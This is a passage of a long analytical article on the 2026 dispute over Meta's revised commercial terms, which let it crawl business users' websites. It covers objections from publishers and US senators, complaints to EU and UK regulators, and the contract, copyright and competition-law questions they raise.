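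Pachal thinks publishers have good reasons to distrust Meta. It once sent them large audiences and paid some of them for content, then stopped doing both when its priorities changed. It also introduced the new terms just as it began charging some accounts, through a subscription called Meta One, to post links to the same content that its bots could crawl for free. But he argues that the larger problem is the lack of agreed rules for what AI agents and the crawlers behind them may do. Without such rules, whoever has the most leverage can write their own, and Meta tried to do so through a contract that its business users could hardly refuse.

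Pachal compares this with a dispute in banking. Axios had reported that banks were seeing more "unauthorized" AI agents in customers' accounts. He writes that most of these were acting for customers who had asked an AI service to access their accounts. Such an agent looks like an intruder to the bank, even though the customer is using it as an assistant. A newspaper would face the same problem if a subscriber asked an agent to log in and summarise an article. The subscriber has paid to read the article, but the newspaper sold access to a person and may not want an AI company's software to copy it.

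There is slightly more law on this than Pachal suggests. In the summer of 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that an AI agent does not itself "access" a computer under the federal hacking law, because only a person can do that. Mike Masnick, who covered the ruling for the technology blog Techdirt, observed that the hard part is working out which person does. In the subscriber's case, it could be the reader who gave the instruction or someone at the company that runs the agent. The answer matters to a newspaper because the reader has permission to log in and the company may not.

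The Internet Engineering Task Force, which adopted robots.txt as a formal standard, is now the site of a dispute over newer rules for automated access. Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, accused some companies of trying to build their business models into its standards. She conceded that AI bots can slow websites or knock them offline, but warned that restrictions meant for AI companies could also obstruct journalists, researchers, the Internet Archive and price-comparison tools, all of which depend on automated access. Judging by her objection, the newer rules are missing partly because the people who would have to agree on them want different things.

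Pachal's argument is most convincing about agents that act for individual users, where even well-meaning companies lack a clear standard to follow. It is a weaker defence of what Meta did in October. When Meta rewrote the clause in its own contract on 16 October, it did not need an international standard to limit the clause to product data, define "advertising and business products", ban the use of articles for training or promise to obey robots.txt.

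## The demands of publishers' associations and US senators

Within a day of Nieman Lab's report, the News/Media Alliance (2026) called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal". It made the statement on 16 October, apparently before Meta removed the word "train" that afternoon. Six days later the alliance's president, Danielle Coffey, sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, an open letter opposing the revised version. The alliance's members account for nearly 90% of daily newspaper circulation in the United States and for more than 500 magazines and digital-only brands.

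### Coffey's letter

Coffey's first complaint was that publishers could not refuse the terms without giving up Meta's business products and the audience they reached through them. She thought it unreasonable that merely having a business account should oblige a publisher to open its website.

Meta would also pay publishers nothing, and it could use their journalism to develop products that compete with them for readers, advertisers and paying licensees. Once it had done so, the harm would be practically impossible to undo. Coffey predicted that publishers who could not earn money from their reporting would produce less of it, and that local and independent publishers would suffer most because they are the least able to leave Meta.

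The complaint about refusal is well founded, but the argument about competing products is harder to assess. Coffey's examples included Meta AI and Muse, Meta's AI agent, which fit the first version of the clause better than the revised one. She acknowledged the revision but thought it changed little, and quoted James Grimmelmann's description of the wording as "still broad enough to drive a truck through". Her argument does not depend on chatbots, because newspapers sell advertising to local businesses and a better tool for making Facebook ads would compete for the same budgets.

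The prediction about local news is less certain. Meta was paying mostly large publishers, such as CNN and USA Today, so a small newspaper would have lost the chance of a licensing deal more than any existing income.

Coffey also called Meta's conduct "an exercise of market power" and anticompetitive, but cited no statute or court ruling. No court or regulator had made such a finding, and she did not mention any complaint to an antitrust authority (Rijo, 2026, *News/Media Alliance gives Meta until Oct 26 to answer on crawling terms*). The claim is difficult to make under American law, which generally allows even a monopolist to drive a hard bargain and intervenes when a company uses its power to exclude competitors. In November 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had not proved that Meta held a monopoly in personal social networking, and the agency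 appealed. Publishers could argue that Meta dominates some other market, such as the distribution of news on social media, but they would have to prove it.

The Alliance was somewhat inconsistent about what it wanted Meta to withdraw. Coffey demanded that Meta withdraw the revised Commercial Terms as a whole, while the Alliance's press release of the same day asked it only to remove the crawling provision, according to Rijo. Nearly all of Coffey's objections concerned that provision, so removing it would have met most of them.

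After withdrawing the terms, Meta was to discuss any future changes with the Alliance and publishers. Coffey listed four topics:

1. the specific products and uses for which Meta wanted scraped content;
2. a way for publishers to opt in to scraping, separate from their access to Meta's business products;
3. the specific crawlers, fetchers and other bots that Meta would use;
4. how Meta would ensure that it respected robots.txt files, registration walls and paywalls.

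The second topic matters most, because if a publisher could keep its Facebook Page without agreeing to scraping, Meta would have to offer something in return for permission to scrape. This may be why payment is not on the list, although Coffey complained about the lack of it. A trade association also has a legal reason to be careful about raising payment, since American antitrust law restricts competitors from agreeing on prices. The Alliance had campaigned for the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would have given publishers an exemption to bargain together with the large platforms.

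Coffey added that if the terms were "not about scraping news sites", as Meta maintained, the company should have no objection to writing that into the contract. She asked for a public response by 26 October. *Publisher groups challenge Meta scraping terms ahead of Oct. 30 deadline* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that she told the trade publication Digiday that without one, "We're going to start having to make some decisions." Meta postponed the terms the day after her letter. *Meta weighs delaying 'alarming' new business terms as backlash grows* (Bell, 2026) reports that on 28 October, two days after her deadline, Meta said it would make no policy changes before consulting publishers.

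### The estimate of $1.9 billion a year

Coffey wrote that, "by one estimate", Meta already owed American publishers nearly $2 billion a year for their journalism. The News/Media Alliance took the figure from *Paying for News: What Google and Meta Owe US Publishers*, a working paper by the economist Haaris Mateen and colleagues that Columbia University published. The paper estimated that Meta owed $1.9 billion a year and Google at least $10 billion.

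Mateen and colleagues reasoned that a platform and a publisher create value together, because news gives people a reason to spend time on Facebook and Facebook gives the publisher an audience. They estimated how much of Facebook's American advertising revenue depended on users' attention to news, then assigned half of it to publishers, on the theory that two parties who need each other would split the gains equally. An annual payment of $1.9 billion therefore implies that about $3.8 billion of revenue depended on news.

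Both steps can be disputed. Meta has long said that news makes up less than 3% of what people see in their Facebook feeds, and that publishers post it voluntarily because they benefit from the traffic. The smaller the share of attention news gets, the less revenue there is to divide. Publishers can answer that Meta chooses what appears in the feed, and that the traffic has since fallen sharply.

The equal split assumes that both sides would lose if they failed to agree. Meta tested this in Canada when it blocked news in August 2023. Later that month, Reuters cited data from the analytics firms Similarweb and Data.ai showing that Canadians were using Facebook about as much as before. If Meta loses little by doing without news, it has no reason to give publishers half of the revenue. But a few weeks in one country are limited evidence, and the usage figures do not show whether the ads Canadians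 saw had become less valuable. The dispute is also about fairness. A company that can easily do without a deal will pay less, but that doesn't make the lower price fair, especially if the company can do without a deal because of its size.

"Owes" is also a strong word for this estimate. Mateen and colleagues calculated what Meta would pay in a fair bargain, and no American court or law had required it to pay that amount.

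The estimate, even if right, is for news that people see on Facebook, much of which publishers post there themselves, whereas the crawling clause concerned articles on publishers' own websites. It also leaves out AI, as Coffey acknowledges in a footnote, so it can't show whether the value of articles for training a model or answering a chatbot's users is higher or lower than $1.9 billion.

Licensing deals are better evidence. In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* between $20 million and $25 million a year to use its content for AI. The deal supports Coffey's more modest point that publishers had a market to lose, although one famous newspaper's price can't be applied to the whole industry.

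### What a notice of non-consent can do

Coffey's letter also gave legal notice that if Meta adopted the revised terms over her members' objections, they "do not consent to them and reserve all of their legal rights". A publisher that closed its business accounts before the terms took effect would hardly need such a notice. The matter is harder to settle for a newspaper that objects through the Alliance and then posts to its Facebook Page after they take effect.

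American contract law judges whether someone has agreed mainly by how a reasonable person would understand their words and conduct. The newspaper's words and conduct conflict, because it rejected the terms and then did what Meta said would count as accepting them. Its existing contract makes the problem worse by already treating continued use as agreement.

A 2004 ruling suggests that a newspaper that kept using its business account would usually be bound by Meta's terms, even if it said it rejected them. In *Register.com v. Verio*, the company Verio had repeatedly taken data from an online register of domain names. Verio knew the owner's conditions but argued that it had never agreed to them. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that someone who takes a benefit while knowing the conditions attached to it accepts those conditions.

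The notice could even hurt the newspaper, because a newspaper that had formally objected to the terms could hardly claim it didn't know about them. The telephone customer who won in the Ninth Circuit in 2007 had not known about the phone company's new terms.

But *Verio* could also help publishers. Verio had collected the data with an automated program, so the ruling supports website owners who want to enforce conditions against crawlers. A newspaper whose terms of use forbid automated copying could argue that Meta accepted those terms by continuing to crawl the site after learning of them. Meta would reply that the Commercial Terms overrode them.

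Coffey also may not have been able to give notice for her members. Meta's contracts are with individual publishers, and a trade association normally needs its members' authorisation to accept or reject a contract for them. A publisher that wanted to rely on the objection would have been safer sending its own.

The notice would be more useful if a court refused to enforce the crawling clause. A publisher might argue that it had agreed under economic duress or that the clause was grossly unfair, and a prompt protest would support its claim that it had no real choice. But courts rarely treat a hard bargain as duress, and Meta would point out that the publisher could have left.

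Without a valid contract, Meta might still argue that publishers had given it permission through their conduct. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada held that a writer had implicitly licensed Google to show stored copies of his web pages because he knew how to prevent this and chose not to. An explicit refusal makes that argument much harder. If Meta copied the articles and lost on fair use, the refusal could also increase the damages by helping to show that the infringement was wilful. Meta could avoid that finding if it had reasonably believed that its copying was lawful.

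In a separate passage, Coffey went further and wrote that Meta had no right to use her members' content "for any purpose" without their express written authorisation. Taken literally, this is wrong. Every publisher with a Page has licensed Meta to display its posts, and those that advertise may also have agreed to crawling and training. An open letter doesn't cancel those permissions, especially if a newspaper keeps buying ads.

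She also wrote that any use of her members' content for AI without written permission was "contrary to applicable law". American courts had not settled that question, and Meta had won *Kadrey*.

### The book publishers and WAN-IFRA

The Association of American Publishers (AAP), which represents book, journal and education publishers, joined the protest on 28 October. AAP president Maria Pallante argued in *Publishers Demand That Meta Drop Onerous New Terms of Service* (2026) that by asking for these rights, Meta was "implicitly acknowledging that permission is required" to use creative works to develop its products. Coffey had not made this argument.

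This is a good debating point but a weak legal argument. Companies often obtain permission they believe they don't need, because a licence is cheaper and more certain than a lawsuit. Meta could also say that it needed permission for things other than copying, such as using test credentials to get past a login. A judge would probably not treat the clause as an admission that training on books or articles is not fair use.

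Pallante's objection to how Meta obtained the permission is more persuasive. She said that Meta was abusing its market power by compelling consent from every commercial user, and that the rights it wanted were "completely unconnected" with what those users did on its services. The second point fits a textbook publisher well. Such a publisher might use Instagram to announce new titles while keeping its teaching materials on a separate website for schools, and Meta would have little need for those materials to carry the announcements. The point applies less well to a shop, because Meta needs current prices from the shop's website to run accurate ads.

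She was also concerned about Meta's competitors, who would not be able to get content for free in the same way. Coffey had concentrated on the harm to publishers. The two harms are connected, because a rival that has to pay for content Meta gets for free will probably offer publishers less or not buy it.

Pallante called the terms an "appalling landgrab". Alex Springer, technical lead at the SPUR Coalition, a publishers' group, thought the wording might be "tone-deaf overreach" by Meta's advertising business, according to Abu-Fadel. But he questioned the timing, because he had seen bot traffic rise quickly after Meta released Muse. He advised publishers to speak to their account managers at Meta, which would be sensible if the clause was a drafting mistake but would do little if it was a deliberate policy.

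The World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA) made more specific demands. It wrote to Meta on the same day as Coffey and published an open letter to Zuckerberg on 29 October, the day after Meta promised to consult the industry. Katz (2026) reports in *News Publishers Demand Meta Stop Using Their Content Without Permission* that the association wanted publishers to be able to block Meta from collecting content from their websites without losing access to Facebook and Instagram, and wanted enforceable safeguards instead of assurances that Meta would consider its concerns.

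Diario de Navarra's *Los editores de noticias exigen a Meta retirar sus planes* (2026), apparently describing the same letter, reports a demand that any news outlet be able to forbid the use of its journalism without penalties to its access, distribution or traffic. Including distribution and traffic is important because Meta could leave a newspaper's Page open but show its posts to fewer people, and the newspaper would find it difficult to prove why its audience had shrunk. A contractual ban on such penalties would need some means of checking compliance, such as an independent audit of how Meta ranks posts.

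A right to block is also weaker than the opt-in that Coffey had proposed, because it lets Meta scrape a site until the publisher objects instead of requiring the publisher's agreement first. A large newspaper with lawyers and engineers might manage equally well under either, but a weekly with three employees might never learn that it could object. WAN-IFRA's demand would still have been easier for Meta to accept, since Meta already said that publishers could refuse its crawlers through robots.txt. The AAP called on Meta to drop the terms and proposed no conditions for a new version.

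### Senators Blackburn and Schiff

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to Meta on 23 October, a few hours after it postponed the terms. She chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. *Senator says planned Meta commercial terms update could harm US businesses* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that she accused the company of trying to exploit American creators and businesses by giving itself "sweeping authority to scrape content" from their websites.

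Blackburn knew that Meta had removed the explicit reference to training, but she thought the change was inadequate. The revised clause still allowed extensive scraping and let Meta use the scraped material to "develop" its business products. Because the clause set no clear limits on how Meta could use the material, including in AI systems, she saw "little assurance" that the company would protect creators' intellectual property. She demanded that Meta withdraw the terms and "come to the table".

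She made the same objection to the word "develop" as Matt Topic, but her concern was broader than Coffey's and covered creators and small businesses as well as news publishers. Meta could have met most of the Alliance's demands by exempting news sites from the clause, but that would not have helped a photographer in Nashville who keeps her portfolio on her own website and finds clients through Instagram.

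Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, also asked Zuckerberg to withdraw the terms. Nieman Lab reported his letter on 27 October under a headline that quoted him calling them "a gross abuse of Meta's power", as Tameez recounts. The postponement four days earlier had evidently not satisfied him. In 2024, as a member of the House of Representatives, Schiff had introduced a bill that would have required AI companies to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data.

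Neither letter had legal force. As a subcommittee chair, Blackburn had somewhat more leverage, because she could call a hearing and invite Meta's executives to testify publicly. Agreement between a conservative Republican and a prominent Democrat also made it harder for Meta to dismiss the criticism as partisan.

Meta answered Blackburn's criticisms in a statement to Reuters. It pointed to the postponement, repeated its earlier defence of the terms, and said the updates "don't give us new rights to supersede such preferences", referring to site owners' preferences in robots.txt.

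That last assurance covered the contract's meaning as well as Meta's plans. But the word "new" limits its value, because it leaves open what rights Meta thought it already had, for example under its advertising contract. Meta also did not answer Blackburn's question whether scraped material could go into AI systems.

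## Complaints to European regulators and the delay to 20 November

European publishers could complain to regulators with the power to forbid the terms, whereas the American senators could only ask Meta to withdraw them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces EU competition law and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that imposes special duties on the largest online platforms. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition law in Britain.

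### The appeals to Brussels and London

The European Publishers Council, a group of chairmen and chief executives of European media companies, raised concerns in the week of Nieman Lab's report. On 20 October, the German newspaper and magazine publishers' associations, the BDZV and the MVFP, asked the Commission to forbid Meta from applying the clause until it had finished examining the matter, as Mantel (2026) reports in *Verleger-Verbände laufen Sturm gegen Crawling-Klausel von Meta*.

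The German associations accused Meta of "unscrupulous theft" and were not reassured by the removal of the word "train". They argued that training is only one of many ways to use articles in AI. Another is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and passes them to a language model to help answer a question. This does not change the model, so even an express ban on training would not prevent it. The associations are right about the technology, but the revised clause probably ruled out this use in Meta's consumer chatbot, though not in the customer service agents it supplies to businesses.

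The Movement for an Open Web, which represents digital advertisers and publishers, complained to both the Commission and the CMA, and its complaint became public on 22 October. According to *Publishers, advertisers ask EU and U.K. regulators to suspend Meta terms* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the group asked for interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply while a regulator investigates. It had earlier complained to the CMA about Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, a case that ended in 2022 with binding commitments from Google.

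Tim Cowen, the group's co-founder, argued that many businesses effectively have no choice but to use Meta's services, and that the terms would force them to sign away their content "with no means of opting out". Meta could then use the content for AI services that competed with those businesses. He also said that Meta would be free to scrape "nearly every website in the world", as quoted in The News International's *Meta faces pressure as publishers and advertisers urge EU, UK to suspend* (2026). This claim is exaggerated, though less than it seems, because the clause also covered pages that other users had linked to on Meta's services. Meta disagreed with the complaint and repeated its earlier defence of the terms.

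The European Publishers Council proposed a more precise rule. Its executive director, Angela Mills Wade, told Reuters that uses beyond those "necessary to provide the specific service requested" should need separate, express permission from the rights holder, as Rijo reports. If a newspaper advertised subscriptions on Instagram, Meta could check the subscription page but would need separate permission to copy the archive. The rule would still let Meta keep product information accurate, which is its stated purpose. Meta and publishers would still disagree about what is necessary, for example if a newspaper used a Meta agent to answer readers' questions about its reporting.

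Swiss publishers also called for the clause to be suspended, and Meta replied that the new terms did not concern journalistic content, according to Netzwoche's *Metas neue Geschäftsbedingungen stossen auf Widerstand* (2026). The revised text did not exempt journalistic content. Switzerland is outside the EU, so its publishers could not rely on the DMA at home.

### Fair access under the Digital Markets Act

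The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission designates because many businesses depend on them to reach customers. The Commission designated Meta in September 2023. Article 6(12) requires gatekeepers to offer businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access to their app stores, search engines and social networks. For Meta, this covers Facebook and Instagram. The Commission classed WhatsApp and Messenger as messaging services, to which this duty does not apply, so a newspaper with only a WhatsApp channel would have a weaker claim.

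According to the law's preamble, conditions are unfair if, among other things, they give the gatekeeper an advantage out of proportion to the service it provides. Matthias Kettemann, a law professor at the University of Innsbruck, thought the German publishers' argument was sound on this point. In *Meta ändert AGB* (Kettemann, Spiecker genannt Döhmann and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert statements, he said that free and extensive rights over a company's entire website bore no relation to what Meta provided in return. Publishers could add that Meta had offered Pages under its 2024 contract without such a licence, so it evidently did not need one to run them.

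Meta could answer that Pages are free and that the revised clause covered only some of its products. A company may reasonably ask for something in return for a free service, but publishers already supply posts that help keep people on Facebook, and a licence to a whole archive is a lot to ask for a profile page.

Regulators have little experience of applying Article 6(12) to a case like this. In November 2025 the Commission opened an investigation, partly under the same provision, into whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers' pages in its search results. The Commission therefore already thought the provision could protect publishers, although that case concerns visibility in search rather than a licence to their content.

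### Abuse of a dominant position

EU competition law allows a company to be dominant but forbids it to abuse its position. Two of the EU treaty's examples of abuse resemble the publishers' complaint: imposing unfair trading conditions, and making a contract depend on extra obligations unrelated to its subject. The German associations relied on the second when they accused Meta of abusive tying. They said publishers would have to provide something extra, of great economic value, that Meta did not need in order to distribute their posts. The treaty's wording fits their complaint better than American tying law does.

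The Commission would first have to show that Meta was dominant in a relevant market. It did this in November 2024, when it fined Meta nearly €800 million over Facebook Marketplace, its classified-ads service. It found Meta dominant in personal social networks across Europe and in display advertising on social media in individual countries. Meta appealed. Part of the case concerned rival classified-ad services that advertised on Meta's platforms, because Meta's contract terms let it use their data to benefit Marketplace. A newspaper that advertised on Facebook could make a similar complaint about the crawling clause, because Meta would be using material from a dependent customer to compete with that customer. The revised clause weakens the comparison unless the publisher can show that Meta's "advertising and business products" compete with its own.

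National authorities can apply EU competition law too. In July 2026 the French competition authority imposed interim measures on Meta and ordered it to negotiate in good faith with press agencies and publishers (Autorité de la concurrence, *Related rights*, 2026). That dispute was about payment for re-using press content on Meta's services. Two French publishers' organisations had complained that Meta was trying to impose its own way of calculating the price.

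### Copyright and contract law

European publishers might also have been able to defeat the clause in court without proving that Meta was dominant. A 2019 EU regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses requires at least 15 days' notice of new terms, clear wording and a right to terminate. Kettemann points out that terms that break these rules are void. The regulation also requires longer notice when businesses need time to adapt. A publisher that had to check its contracts with hundreds of freelancers could have argued that the original timetable was too short.

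Kettemann thought that where German law governs the contract, the clause would be both surprising and unreasonably one-sided, two grounds on which German courts refuse to enforce standard terms. If it is unclear which rights were granted, German copyright law also presumes that an author or publisher granted only those the contract's purpose requires, and a newspaper's contract with Meta does not require anyone to copy the newspaper's archive.

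Kettemann also doubted that test credentials would give Meta the lawful access it needs to rely on the EU's exception for text and data mining. He accepted that Meta could legitimately check the pages behind ads for fraud or malware. His main worry was that a court might strike down the clause only after Meta had crawled the sites.

A free licence could also conflict with national rules on payment. In May 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that member states may entitle press publishers to fair remuneration when those publishers authorise online services to use their publications (*Member States may make provision for publishers of press publications*, 2026). Meta had brought the case to challenge Italy's system. An Italian publisher could now argue that Meta owes it money even if the Commercial Terms count as permission.

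### The request for interim measures

The Commission can impose interim measures under competition law only if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Harm to individual publishers is not enough by itself. The DMA's test suits publishers better because it covers damage to a gatekeeper's business users, but the Commission must first open formal proceedings. The CMA has a lower threshold than either and can act to prevent significant damage to a particular business or group of businesses.

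The publishers had a good argument that training on their articles would do irreparable harm. Their argument that Meta would train on them was weaker, because Meta denied any such plan and had deleted the word "train".

The Commission has used this power against Meta. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, it found a risk of irreparable harm to the market and ordered the company to restore AI assistants' previous access to WhatsApp for up to three years while it investigates. But such orders take time. The first under the Commission's current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, came nearly four months after the investigation opened. The Movement for an Open Web's complaint became public only eight days before Meta's terms were due to start.

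### The delay of 23 October

On the afternoon of Friday 23 October, Meta told Reuters by email that it was moving the start date from 30 October to 20 November. Rijo points out that the delay applied to the Commercial Terms and the Self-Serve Ad Terms. The statement did not mention the other two contracts Meta was revising. Meta said it wanted more time to explain to partners and stakeholders "what's changing and what's not". It also promised to explain how it used crawlers and to make clear that site owners could still state their preferences in robots.txt.

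Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Meta delays business terms update over data scraping concerns* that Meta presented the problem as a misunderstanding. The CMA, however, said that the delay followed "active engagement" with Meta. It had met the company on Wednesday 21 October and described the discussions as urgent. The Commission had also talked to Meta about the terms. This does not prove that the regulators caused the delay, especially as the News/Media Alliance had published its open letter the day before. But Meta could have acted earlier if it only wanted to explain its terms, and the regulators' involvement is the most likely reason for the sudden change of date.

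The delay also weakened the case for interim measures, which depend on urgency, because regulators now had four weeks instead of one before the terms applied. Reuters wrote that the decision "could stave off potential regulatory action", but in Britain the CMA (2026) opened an investigation on 30 October.

For a few days, Meta's own pages gave different dates. Its Business Help Center listed 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Delays Business Terms to Nov. 20 After Publisher Objections* (2026), but Rijo found that the preview page for UK users still gave 30 October that evening. This was probably a slow update, and by 28 October a preview page showed the new date. In the meantime, a British publisher that read only the UK page would have thought it had a week to leave Facebook or accept the terms.

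Critics' more serious objection was that Meta had delayed the terms without changing the text. The publishers' lawyers had objected to what the wording permitted, which three weeks of explanation would not change. After the announcement, the European Publishers Council again criticised the lack of clear contractual safeguards and still wanted regulators to suspend the terms while they investigated. Mills Wade said that a publisher should not have to give Meta broad rights to its site and back catalogue just because it runs a Page or promotes subscriptions.

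The Movement for an Open Web was more pleased, calling Meta's retreat and the CMA's investigation a "significant win", according to the Free Speech Center. But Cowen warned that large technology companies would keep behaving this way unless regulators quickly made clear that it was unacceptable. Even without a new text, the extra weeks helped publishers by giving lawyers time to study the contracts and regulators time to decide what to do.

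### The Commission's position up to December

The Commission told Reuters in October that it would assess the Movement for an Open Web's complaint under its normal procedures, and it welcomed the delay. Its spokeswoman Sara Simonini later said it was committed to ensuring that Meta complied with EU law, and mentioned the ban on abusing a dominant position and gatekeepers' duty to offer fair terms. In November, after Meta had paused the terms indefinitely, the Commission told the German news agency dpa that it had received several complaints and was examining them carefully, BÖRSE ONLINE reported. Examining a complaint is a preliminary step, and as of early December the Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case about the terms.

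Two other Commission actions are easy to confuse with such a case. In October it requested information from AI companies that had not published the summaries of their training data required by the EU's AI Act. It did not name the companies, so Meta may or may not have been among them. On 3 December it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, but that finding concerned scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

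In November, without waiting for Brussels, the German associations sent Meta an *Abmahnung*, a formal warning that German claimants commonly send before going to court. They demanded that Meta make a legally binding promise to abandon the changes, and that it not disadvantage publishers on Facebook and Instagram for refusing to let it use their content. If Meta does not sign the promise, the associations can ask a German court for an injunction.

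## The British response, from calls to delete accounts to a competition investigation

The Movement for an Open Web had complained about the terms to the CMA and the European Commission, but it wanted publishers to act without waiting for the regulators. *Publishers urged to delete Facebook and Instagram accounts over T&Cs change* (Ponsford, 2026) reported on 19 October that the group was advising publishers to stop using their Meta business accounts and delete them before 30 October. These accounts included Facebook Pages, Instagram business accounts, WhatsApp Business, Ads Manager, and Business Manager or Business Suite. The group also advised publishers to state in their websites' terms of use that they prohibit all scraping and will charge for it.

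James Rosewell, the group's director, believed the new terms would apply to any business with a Meta account, even if Meta did not label it a business account. The draft partly supports him, because it defined business use by what the owner did with an account. Someone who sold furniture through a personal profile would probably have been covered.

It is less clear whether publishers had to delete anything. The draft required businesses that disagreed to "stop all access or use" of Meta's products for commercial purposes, so a newspaper could arguably have complied by no longer posting or advertising. But a dormant Page still shows the newspaper's name and links to its website, and Meta might have called that continued use. Deleting the Page would have removed the doubt, but the newspaper would have lost its followers and old posts there. Abu-Fadel noted that Press Gazette, which published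 Ponsford's article, had not established that deletion was necessary.

### What leaving would cost and achieve

The average British internet user spent 79 minutes a day on Meta's services in April 2026, according to figures from the audience-measurement service Ipsos iris that Abu-Fadel cites. People spend most of that time on things other than news, so the figure overstates the readership a newspaper would lose. It better reflects what the newspaper would lose as an advertiser, since people can see an ad for a subscription while looking at a friend's photographs.

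A newspaper that left Meta alone would mainly help its competitors, whose posts and ads would replace its own. Many newspapers leaving together would put more pressure on Meta, although it had already shown in Canada that it could do without news. An agreement among competing newspapers to boycott Meta could also break competition law, which is one reason for this advice to come from an outside campaign group.

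Deleting accounts would have denied Meta a contractual permission, but it would not have stopped Meta's crawlers from scraping the open web. The permission was especially valuable in Britain because British copyright law has no general fair use defence, and its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. A company that copied articles in Britain to train a commercial model would therefore normally need a licence. Publishers suing over such copying would still have to show that it took place in Britain. In 2025 Getty Images, a picture agency, dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image generator, because it had too little evidence that the training happened in Britain.

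At least two publishers decided to leave. *Meta ‘holding publishers over a barrel’, says News Media Association chief* (Brooker, 2026) names *Fjell-Ljom*, a local newspaper in Røros, Norway, and *McKinley Park News*, a local news outlet in the United States. They are exceptions to Danielle Coffey's prediction that local publishers would be the least able to leave. A small paper whose readers already visit its website may have less to lose than one still trying to find subscribers, though two cases are too few to show a pattern.

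Both publishers had announced their decisions by 4 November. While the new terms are on hold, publishers have less reason to delete a Page than to give up Ads Manager, because the Self-Serve Ad Terms contain a crawling clause and the Commercial Terms in force do not. A newspaper that wanted to withhold permission to crawl its site could probably keep its Page and stop buying ads, although this would not oblige Meta to delete anything it had already collected.

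### The News Media Association and the House of Lords

Theo Bamber, chief executive of the News Media Association, the trade body for Britain's national and regional newspapers, called the terms a "shameless landgrab" and asked ministers and regulators to prevent Meta from "setting this dreadful precedent". He accused Meta of wanting to scrape "anything and everything" to train its AI products. His accusation matched the first version of the clause better than the one Meta had posted three days earlier, which no longer mentioned training.

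The next day, 20 October, the CMA's leaders appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Baroness Fleet, a Conservative peer and former editor of the *Evening Standard*, warned them that the change would affect almost every British news publisher. She called it "clearly uncompetitive leverage of Meta's strategic market position", as reported by Tobitt (2026) in *UK competition watchdog 'very alive' to risks from sweeping Meta scraping change*.

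Will Hayter, who runs the CMA's digital markets work, replied that this was "very much the complaint" publishers were making, without saying whether he agreed. The chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the CMA shared the concerns "at face value" but needed to understand the change better before choosing between informal and formal steps. The CMA had already written to Meta, and Hayter met the company two days before it postponed the terms.

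Bamber did not think the postponement solved anything. On 4 November he asked the government to give the CMA public and "full-throated" support in using its newer digital markets powers against Meta. He thought the CMA was better placed than any other regulator in the world to make Meta change course.

Ministers cannot tell the CMA how to decide a particular case, so their support would have no direct legal effect, but it could still matter. In January 2025, while pressing regulators to do more for economic growth, the government replaced the CMA's chairman with a former head of Amazon's British business. After that, the CMA might hesitate to confront a large American company if it expected ministers to object. Bamber's request suggests that ministers had not yet backed the CMA as publicly as he wanted.

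### The competition investigation

The CMA had already opened a formal investigation on 30 October, the day Meta had first chosen for the new terms. It acted under Chapter II of the Competition Act 1998, which forbids a company to abuse a dominant position in a way that may affect trade within the United Kingdom. The CMA needs only reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement to open a case, and it stressed that it had not decided whether Meta had broken the law.

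The CMA said it was concerned that Meta might be imposing unfair trading conditions on thousands of British businesses that rely on it to reach customers and audiences. It had heard from the News Media Association and the Movement for an Open Web, among others. A separate CMA inquiry concerns how Meta One, the paid subscription, affects small businesses that post links without subscribing.

The CMA's public page for the case, *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026), sets out two questions. The CMA must first establish whether Meta is dominant in at least one British market, because otherwise the case fails even if the terms are unfair. If Meta is dominant, the CMA must then decide whether Meta's existing terms, or the revisions to them, abuse that position.

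### Whether Meta is dominant

A company is dominant if it can act largely independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. Dominance is legal in itself. Competition authorities generally presume it when a company's market share stays above 50%, and British guidance treats it as unlikely below 40%.

Those shares depend on how the CMA defines the market. Competition authorities usually ask whether customers would switch to something else if a supplier raised its price by 5 or 10%. A Facebook Page is free, so the CMA would have to ask how publishers would respond to worse terms. If most would move their effort to TikTok or YouTube, those services belong in the same market and Meta's share is smaller. If nearly all would stay, the market is narrower and Meta is more likely to dominate it.

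Publishers use Meta in two ways, and the answer may differ between them. When they buy ads, they are customers in an advertising market. The CMA studied that market in 2020 and found that Facebook had more than half of the £5.5 billion that Britain spent on online display advertising. The European Commission reached a similar conclusion about advertising on social media in 2024. But the British figures are for 2019, and TikTok has grown a lot since then, so the CMA will need newer figures.

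Press Gazette more recently calculated that Google and Meta together received at least £28 billion of the £46.7 billion spent on advertising in Britain in the previous year, or about 60%. This estimate is less useful here because it combines two competitors and compares their income with spending on all advertising, including television and print. It shows that the two companies are very large, but not that Meta dominates any particular market.

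Publishers also use Meta to find readers without paying for ads. Meta can argue that publishers no longer depend on it for this, because visits to news sites from Facebook have fallen steeply. Publishers can reply that they stayed even after Meta reduced their traffic, which suggests they had nowhere comparable to go. Both arguments are reasonable, and the CMA could test them by asking how many readers and subscribers publishers gain through Meta and how many of those they could have reached elsewhere.

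Meta will probably cite in its defence the American ruling that it had no monopoly in personal social networking. The ruling does not bind the CMA, and it concerned services that people use to keep up with friends and family, not the advertising that a newspaper buys to find subscribers. Still, the judge treated TikTok and YouTube as serious competitors for people's time, and advertisers tend to follow their audience.

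### When unfair terms are an abuse

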